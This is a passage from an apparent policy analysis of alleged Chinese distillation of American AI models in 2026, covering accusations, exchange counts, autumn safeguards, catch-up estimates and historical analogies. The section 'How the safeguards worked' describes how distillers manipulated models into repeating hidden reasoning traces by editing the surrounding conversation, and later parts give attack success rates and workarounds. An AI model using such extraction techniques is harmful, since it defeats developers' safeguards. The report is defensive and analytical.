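### The accusations

OpenAI was the first large American developer to complain. Soon after R1's release, it and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free ride" on American work through distillation that had grown more sophisticated despite OpenAI's defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September.

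Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers on distillation. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported campaigns by seven developers and gave totals for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the developers got access through resellers, fake accounts and stolen credentials.

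| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
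| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total | | |

The daily averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its average daily rate is more than half of Alibaba's. SenseTime, the seventh company in the September report, has no total either. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

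In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. This count cannot simply be combined with those from February and September, because its period overlaps with the one in the table. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising Alibaba's traffic.

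Anthropic says that it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence of who was using Claude is fairly specific, though outsiders cannot check it. There is less evidence of what the companies did with Claude's replies. For example, Anthropic says that Alibaba's transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not say how much they improved those models.

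The NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 8 September 2026). The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring the data.

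The agencies call distillation the core because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows that the companies wanted the data, but not that their models would be poor without it. Some of the details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before any of the three came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 came out in August, after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI invites people to download and build on.

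Accounts of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 also conflict. In July, researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The agencies' advisory then stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Two days later, Anthropic reported that only one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable that it described was by Z.ai. Moonshot may have obtained Fable's outputs through resellers without Anthropic noticing. If not, either the advisory or Anthropic's report is wrong or incomplete.

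### The replies from China

Most of the formal denials have come from the Chinese government. The Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an American monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also said distillation was common practice worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. China's embassy in Washington described the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's progress.

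The companies have said much less. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six replied immediately when Bloomberg asked them about the advisory. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment on Anthropic's September report either, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The closest any company has come to a denial is DeepSeek's statement that text by OpenAI's models entered R1's training data only through ordinary web pages. The lack of comment does not amount to an admission, especially from companies facing possible sanctions.

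Developers and governments disagree about whether distillation is fair, though the answer does not affect how much followers gain from it. Distillation itself is legal, as Reuters noted, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Chinese officials told American counterparts in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. The charge of double standards has some force, since music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic says this training is fair use.

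An American official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in computing power lies between these positions, because the saving is a large advantage but a follower could not have used it without also being good in those other areas.

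### Why volume is weak evidence of benefit

Comparisons among Chinese companies give no sign that those with the most detected distillation exchanges had the best models. Alibaba had more than six times as many detected exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, yet in late November Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's detected total was about a fortieth of Alibaba's, but its GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June. These comparisons involve few companies and cannot show that distillation was useless.

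Timing complicates even this comparison, because data can help only the models a company finishes after gathering it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so most of the exchanges Anthropic counted in June and July probably came too late for that model and would have gone into GLM-5.3 instead.

Exchanges are also a poor unit of measurement, because one may contain a long worked solution and another only a mark out of ten. If a follower has its model try 10,000 tasks 16 times each and uses a released model to grade every attempt, one round of practice takes 160,000 exchanges. Z.ai had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, but Anthropic says that most of them served to clean up outputs Z.ai had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies as if their own models had written them. Alibaba used Claude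 partly as a research assistant.

More data also brings diminishing returns. The *s1* model reached 50% on the AIME with 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek's student of the same size reached 72.6% with about 800,000. The teachers and starting models differed, so the comparison is rough, but the first thousand examples seem to have added about as many points as the next several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its 13 million exchanges. At the same average length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain more than a trillion. Lambert thought that MiniMax's amount could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, but nobody has shown that ten times as much data would even double the improvement.

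Anthropic's numbers, moreover, include only what it detected on its own model. Z.ai looks like a small user of Claude, but the agencies say it had also distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that hides well, or buys transcripts as SenseTime allegedly did, will have a low count however much it benefits. A company whose models are behind also has more to learn, so it may distil more.

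A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. The Chinese companies could do this, but have not published such a comparison for their flagship models. The next best evidence is what happened to them when American developers cut off their access.

### Which models followers choose to copy

Followers evidently prefer to distil the newest model they can get. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ease of access also matters. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cyber skills but found the safeguards too obstructive, so it turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. It used the other company's model to solve problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

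Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. An attempt may have gone undetected, but large-scale distillation takes many accounts, which would be hard to hide among a small group of approved partners. The strongest argument for withholding models is that followers can't use a model they can't query to generate training data or grade their experiments.

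Withholding new models would not undo past distillation. Followers could keep training on the answers and traces they have stored, and older public models would remain good enough for many narrow tasks. But followers would lose a source of better training data, and that loss would matter more as the withheld models improved.

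## What happened when American developers blocked distillation in autumn 2026

From September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their public models much harder to distil while continuing to sell them. This was a partial natural experiment. If followers depend heavily on distillation, losing much of it should have slowed them. By late November, people close to three Chinese developers were describing delays or predicting a longer lag, though American chip policy had also changed in the meantime.

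### How the safeguards worked

Leading developers had hidden their models' reasoning traces since o1, but distillers had found ways to recover them. In a long exchange with a model, a customer's program can send back the earlier conversation, including a protected record of the model's reasoning. A distiller could alter the text around that record and get the model to repeat its reasoning openly, for instance as a translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described a campaign to extract reasoning, which had begun by early July. The operators had manipulated the model into revealing its hidden reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

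Anthropic first stopped accounts opened after 31 August from editing the conversation around a reasoning trace on its newest models. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the company also stopped older Claude models, which had weaker protections, from reading traces written by newer ones. It trained two classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and looked for networks of fake accounts by comparing their wording, timing and payment methods. On 24 September it started charging for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts would cost money. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the editing restriction covers every account that uses the API, according to *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers.

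The South Korean broadcaster SBS relayed a 25 November report by The Information, a technology news outlet, in which Chinese developers described the effects. They said that American models gave shallower answers to suspected distillation requests or passed them to a weaker model. Some OpenAI models gave worse answers to accounts that asked too many questions in an hour. Worse answers could do more damage than a refusal, because a distiller that doesn't notice the drop in quality will train its student model on bad examples. One researcher believed that GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models left a statistical fingerprint in their answers by choosing less common words that still read naturally. A fingerprint doesn't stop anyone from training on the text, but it might help the model's developer prove later that someone had.

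### What the 90 to 99% figure measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cited early evidence that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic was counting reasoning tokens and found that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them. The count excludes ordinary answers and the grades and corrections that followers also collect.

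Anthropic made the count on its own platform, and nobody outside the company has audited it. The count presumably misses any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise, so it could fall because distillers had learned to hide better rather than because they had given up. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. The company doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

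Followers would also be left with ten times as much at 90% as at 99%. A tenth of the exchanges in Anthropic's September report would be 19 million, more than all those it had reported in February, while a hundredth would be less than 2 million. These numbers only illustrate the range, because exchanges are not reasoning tokens. But at the lower end of Anthropic's claim, a determined follower could still have had plenty to train on.

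On 20 November, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with stronger safeguards, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The paper describes tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced in answer to an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate of a second attack, on reasoning from the current request, fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports.

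Even a success rate of 0.2% matters if the attacker can keep trying. *s1* used only 1,000 traces to raise its model's AIME score to 50%. If each successful attack yields one usable trace, collecting 1,000 would have taken about 1,900 attempts before the change and about 500,000 after it. That is still small compared with the volumes Chinese developers had been sending to Claude. The safeguards therefore also depend on catching the attackers' accounts, and OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

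OpenAI also tested how much the hidden traces help a student model. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cyber security. One copy learned from the exact traces, and the other from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see. After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when allowed the largest amount of computing tested. With less computing, the other student did better.

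OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The result also suggests that, at least in these two subjects, a follower with a good training process of its own may lose less than a 99% fall in reasoning tokens implies. The output customers see is still useful to a follower, and leaders can't hide it without making the product worse.

Chinese companies seem to have adapted along these lines. Employees told The Information that extracting the full reasoning of the most advanced American models was becoming almost impossible, but their companies have in-house teams that experiment with new methods. In one method, an American model and the company's own model answer the same question, and the American model then criticises the other's answer and suggests corrections. The company repeats this to improve quality, without needing to see the American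 model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers may not cover its older models. KultureGeek's list of protected models starts with the fifth generation, which leaves out Opus 4.6, which Z.ai had used as a grader before it released GLM-5.3.

### The delays reported in November

The clearest claim of harm concerns Z.ai. Two people told Reuters that the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. One of them said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

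Another person told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot. As data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases had made them more attractive to distill. But in July Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says the company denied that they came from distillation. This denial is firmer than DeepSeek's statement about the web pages in R1's training data.

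The only estimate of the lag comes from DeepSeek. A source told The Information that people inside the company estimated that it was three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if American developers blocked distillation completely. Chinese developers have not yet faced a complete block. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* attributed the nine-month figure to chip controls as well as a block on distillation, but SBS attributed it only to the block.

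### DeepSeek's estimate in the catch-up model

In the catch-up model, the lag settles at (g − a) / (k × g) years, where g is the frontier's progress, a is the follower's own research, and k is the strength of spillover. If g and a stay the same, the lag is inversely proportional to k. A rise in the lag from six months to nine therefore implies that spillover fell by a third, and a rise from three months to nine implies that it fell by two thirds. The estimate relayed by 80,000 Hours would imply a fall of half.

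With the earlier example's values of g = 15 and a = 9, a nine-month lag corresponds to a k of about 0.53 whichever starting point is right. That remaining spillover would have to come from channels other than distillation. The lag would grow slowly toward its new level:

| Lag before the block | Spillover lost | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
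| 6 months | one third | 6.4 months | 7.2 months | 8.0 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | two thirds | 3.7 months | 5.5 months | 6.9 months | 9 months |

On this reading, the people at DeepSeek expected the company's lag to grow by three to six months and then stay stable.

The nine-month estimate came without a date, so it could be read in two ways. It could be the level where the lag settles, in which case fast following would continue. Or it could be a forecast for a particular time, such as the company's next major release. With no spillover at all, a follower that started six months behind would reach a nine-month lag after seven and a half months, and one that started three months behind would reach it after fifteen. Both would then keep falling further behind. A lasting level seems the more natural reading, because a developer that loses distillation still has other ways to learn, but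 the estimate is a single sentence from one source, which isn't enough to settle the question.

The table also shows that even a complete block would have lengthened the lag by only about 11 to 23 days after three months, so there was little to measure by December. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was less far behind at its release in early November than K3 had been. That doesn't show that the safeguards failed, because Moonshot may well have trained K3.1 Pro partly on data it had collected before September. Models that followers train mainly on data gathered under the new restrictions will be better evidence, but few of those can have appeared yet.

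### Did the safeguards cause the delays?

Each of the three important claims, about Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, rests on one anonymous person. The sources may also have motives, since a manager whose flagship model is late would rather blame American safeguards than his own engineers. But saying that the safeguards hurt amounts to admitting that the company distils, which could invite sanctions and contradicts what Moonshot has told the press. People seldom invent admissions of that kind, so the claim that the safeguards slowed development is fairly credible, though how much they slowed it is far less certain.

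The computing rule makes this harder to judge. Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Reuters' account of GLM-5.5 helps to separate the effect of this rule from that of the safeguards. Z.ai first aimed to release the model in November and then, it seems, by the end of the year, and Reuters' source said that the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, the safeguards account for only part of a delay of about a month, and the rule could add up to three months, or longer. Moonshot expects that the interval between its major releases could double from six months to a year, but this too is because of computing power, not distillation.

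Z.ai released its intermediate model, GLM-5.4, but held back its flagship, which seems to fit limits on computing power better than the safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that efforts against distillation have a nearer-term effect on intermediate releases, because they interfere with post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training. Limits on computing power mainly hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagships. A flagship also needs post-training, so the safeguards could have delayed its final stage, but a model four times the size of its predecessor can easily be late for ordinary reasons. No outsider knows how good GLM-5.4 would have been with unrestricted access to Claude.

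Differences between the companies may eventually separate the effects of the computing rule from those of blocking distillation. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei on alternatives. If the computing rule matters most, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall back further than the other two. If losing distillation matters most, DeepSeek should fall back too, even though it is less exposed to the rule. DeepSeek's next releases will therefore be a cleaner test of the effect of blocking distillation than Moonshot's, although a difficult switch to Huawei's chips could also slow DeepSeek.

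### Why one leader can undo the others' restraint

Blocking distillation is a weaker measure than withholding a model. Claude and GPT-6 stayed on sale throughout the autumn, so followers could still test what the models could do and buy answers through accounts that escaped detection. They could do neither with a model kept inside the company. DeepSeek's figure of nine months is an estimate for the loss of distillation alone, and the lag would presumably grow by more if every leader withheld its best models.

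The leading developers did not all block distillation equally, however. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models shows that a follower needs only a teacher model that is better than its own and that it can still query, even if it isn't the best. According to Tom's Hardware, Google and Meta were both ahead of every Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index in late November.

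The catch-up model can be used to estimate roughly how much of the loss such a switch recovers. Suppose the best teacher still available is two months behind the leader and improves at the same pace. If distillation provides between a third and two thirds of all spillover, as DeepSeek's estimate implies, using the older teacher adds about three to six weeks to the follower's lag, while a complete block would add three to six months. One leader that stayed open would therefore prevent more than three quarters of that added lag, even if all the others closed.

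This calculation leaves out the difficulty of changing teachers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, and that fitting new data into a training process is a research problem. MiniMax switched teachers quickly, but only from one Claude model to another. Learning to use Google's outputs as well as Claude's could take longer, which may be one reason Moonshot slowed down despite finding substitutes.

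Leading developers also have a financial reason to leave the blocking to others. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A competitor with looser controls can win some of that business. The temptation to keep controls loose is probably greatest for a developer slightly behind the frontier, which needs the sales more and has less of a lead to protect.

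Anthropic has called for cooperation between model developers and the cloud companies that resell access to their models. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have joined forces against distillation. If Reuters' source is right, Moonshot still found Google's models attractive in late November, despite that alliance. Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

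Even if all the closed developers adopted the same safeguards, followers could distil open-weight models, whose full reasoning they can read and whose developers can't stop them by banning accounts. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so distilling them would help companies trying to catch up with Moonshot or Z.ai far more than it would help Moonshot or Z.ai.

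## What followers can learn without access to the model

A follower that can't query a leader's model can still learn from the leader. The easiest things to learn are that the model exists and what it can do. Leaders also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found, and papers about their methods. Other developers release open-weight models that anyone can study. Researchers change employers, and some people talk about work they are supposed to keep secret.

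How many of these channels stay open depends on how much the leader hides:

| Channel | Restricted release | Announced but unreleased model | Model nobody outside knows of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that something works | Open, and partners can confirm the claims | Open, if followers believe the developer | Closed until somebody talks |
| Papers and system cards | Partly open, as the developer chooses | Mostly closed, apart from results the developer wants to show | Closed, though older papers remain |
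| Other developers' open-weight models | Open | Open | Open |
| Researchers who change employer | Open | Open | Open |
| Leaks and gossip | Open, with more people who could talk | Open | Narrower, but a leak also reveals that the model exists |

Employees of a leading developer know what it has built even if it announces nothing. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* introduces the three researchers behind OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model of 2025. When so few people understand a method best, one of them can take much of it to a competitor by changing jobs. Chinese followers probably gain less from such moves than American or European ones. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does,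 even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Open-weight models mostly help followers learn from one another, since the strongest ones are Chinese. This raises the follower's own yearly progress (*a* in the catch-up model), and it can continue whatever the leaders do, as long as followers keep releasing their weights. After DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese company Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5, but Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

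### Why the news alone helps

Suppose a follower could spend $100 million trying to build a new kind of model that would earn it $500 million, and thinks the attempt has a 10% chance of success. On average it would earn $50 million, half the cost, so it doesn't try. A competitor then announces that it has built such a model, and the follower raises its estimate to 60%. The attempt would still cost $100 million but would now earn $300 million on average, so the announcement has made it worth starting.

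On 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They responded by setting a new internal model to work on all the open problems, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 88 hours later, copies of the model, working together and using tools, had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down.

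The rumour was partly wrong. OpenAI later traced it to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, which is not one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August, so a distorted version reached a competitor within 17 days. By OpenAI's account, it learned nothing of their method, but the rumour helped prompt the project, along with the new model's unusually good test results.

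A follower could not have used the rumour in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI also had a model more capable than any on sale. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year, using publicly sold models extensively.

### What o1 gave away

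OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, but its announcement revealed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works and that results improve further when a model spends longer on a question. Several developers built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If that is true, a well-equipped laboratory needed little more than the announcement, although Anthropic may already have been working on something similar. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lags longer than those measured from the announcement.

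An experiment in DeepSeek's paper on R1 helps to show what a follower needed. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero from its own base model, without worked examples of reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the required format. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to above 70%. This training used neither o1's hidden traces nor its visible answers. R1 itself went through further stages, including training on worked examples.

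The experiment doesn't rule out OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek distilled its models, because DeepSeek could have used their outputs to save time even if its method works without them. The training data for R1-Zero's base model also included some of OpenAI's text from the web. The paper therefore supports only the conclusion that a developer with a strong base model could get most of the way to o1's mathematical ability without seeing how o1 reasoned.

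The o1-preview case is limited evidence about what would happen if developers kept their models internal, because OpenAI sold access to the model. It hid the reasoning traces, but followers could still measure what the model could do, try it on their own problems and see where it failed.

### Announced but unreleased models

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of what an announcement alone can do. Google's DeepMind built the system to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and it won an international contest by a wide margin in late 2020. For months, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. It compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, used the attention mechanism found in language models, and predicted the structure directly with a single trained system. DeepMind had not yet published the exact architecture or training methods.

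A small academic team nevertheless built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, it scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and may have taken about half as much computing power to train. Closing the remaining gap might have taken much longer, but nobody can know because DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

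Conditions were unusually good for the academics. Both teams could train on the same public collection of known protein structures, and the contest gave them a clear measure of success. Computing power was hardly an obstacle either. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training DeepSeek's R1 took more than a thousand times as much computation as training DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. A frontier language model also has to do well at thousands of different tasks, and no single public dataset covers them all.

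In July 2025, OpenAI announced that a model it was withholding from release had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the researchers said the model used new general-purpose techniques and could reason for hours without tools, but gave no technical details. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that DeepSeek said had also solved five of the six.

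DeepSeek took four months to follow, which is about the usual lag between open-weight models and the frontier, so keeping OpenAI's gold-medal model off the market doesn't seem to have delayed DeepSeek much. But DeepSeek also had help from Google's announcement of its own gold-medal result, the published contest problems and solutions, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had meanwhile put on sale.

### A secret that stayed secret

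British government cryptographers discovered public-key cryptography in the 1970s and kept it secret, but outsiders rediscovered it within a few years. The technique lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps private a second key, which is the only one that can decrypt it. James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key.

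GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997. In 1976, two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. The lags ranged from about two years for Williamson's method to six for Ellis's idea. They are much longer than those for o1 and AlphaFold 2, as one would expect when outsiders don't know there is anything to look for.

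The same history shows the value of knowing that a solution might exist. GCHQ's mathematicians had spent three years trying to turn Ellis's idea into a working method when Cocks, a newcomer, heard of the problem and found one in an evening. Outside GCHQ, Rivest and his colleagues found a method only about half a year after Diffie and Hellman published. An open announcement brings a problem to many more people, one of whom may have the right background.

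Public-key cryptography took a few good mathematicians and almost no equipment, so people at dozens of universities could have discovered it. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier AI model, which makes independent discovery less likely. However, far more people now work on AI than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and they mostly know which directions look promising. GCHQ also made little use of its secret discovery, so it didn't lead to further ones, whereas a company that used a withheld model for research would be trying to make further discoveries with it.

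### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. This well-known case is hard to interpret because the Soviets used several of the channels at once. Soviet scientists got their first hint in 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this silence pointed to a secret project. A leading AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing or releasing models might likewise reveal that it had a secret project.

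After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb was possible. Within days the American government published the Smyth Report, which explained how the project had produced its nuclear material but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied that design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, spying saved two or three years. Without it, the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb six or seven years after the United States, using the Smyth Report and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

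Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and the design could do little to speed up that work. Computing power limits AI followers in a similar way. But the first Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly just by matching the one dropped on Nagasaki, while an AI follower has to catch up with a frontier that keeps moving. If the frontier advances at the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI has measured, a four-year lag would be a gap of 56 points, seven times the gap in early 2026.

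### What 722 manuscripts reveal about an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, so followers could read the work without being able to use the model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reported that the same model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

Followers learned a good deal about the model's capability. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 problems, and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. The results include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. Followers also learned that such work can be cheap. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues put very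 roughly at $100 to $1,000. A follower that had concluded from Navier–Stokes that research mathematics takes millions of dollars and thousands of agents could now revise that view.

Followers can learn less from the manuscripts about how far the model was ahead of those on sale. When OpenAI published ten results from its then unreleased model Astra in August, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. In October it gave the number as about 4,000. Leech and colleagues note that this implies a success rate of 9%, far below the 45% that OpenAI had reported earlier. But the manuscripts contain only the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of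 Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more.

Outsiders would also need to know which of these problems a released model could have solved. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised this objection to an earlier result, an internal OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old geometrical conjecture by Paul Erdős. A mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy, to reproduce it. Reproducing a result is easier than finding it, particularly after an announcement that a widely believed conjecture is false. But thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a user who says that his agents, running released models, had solved some of the October problems beforehand. Meta also said that mathematicians had solved five open problems with the help of its Muse Spark model in an ordinary chat window. Released models may therefore have been capable of some of the results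 that seemed to require an internal model.

Some of the proofs may also be wrong. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14. It had supplied complete proofs for 42% of the problems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, but nobody had confirmed by that date that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution, though.

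#### Method

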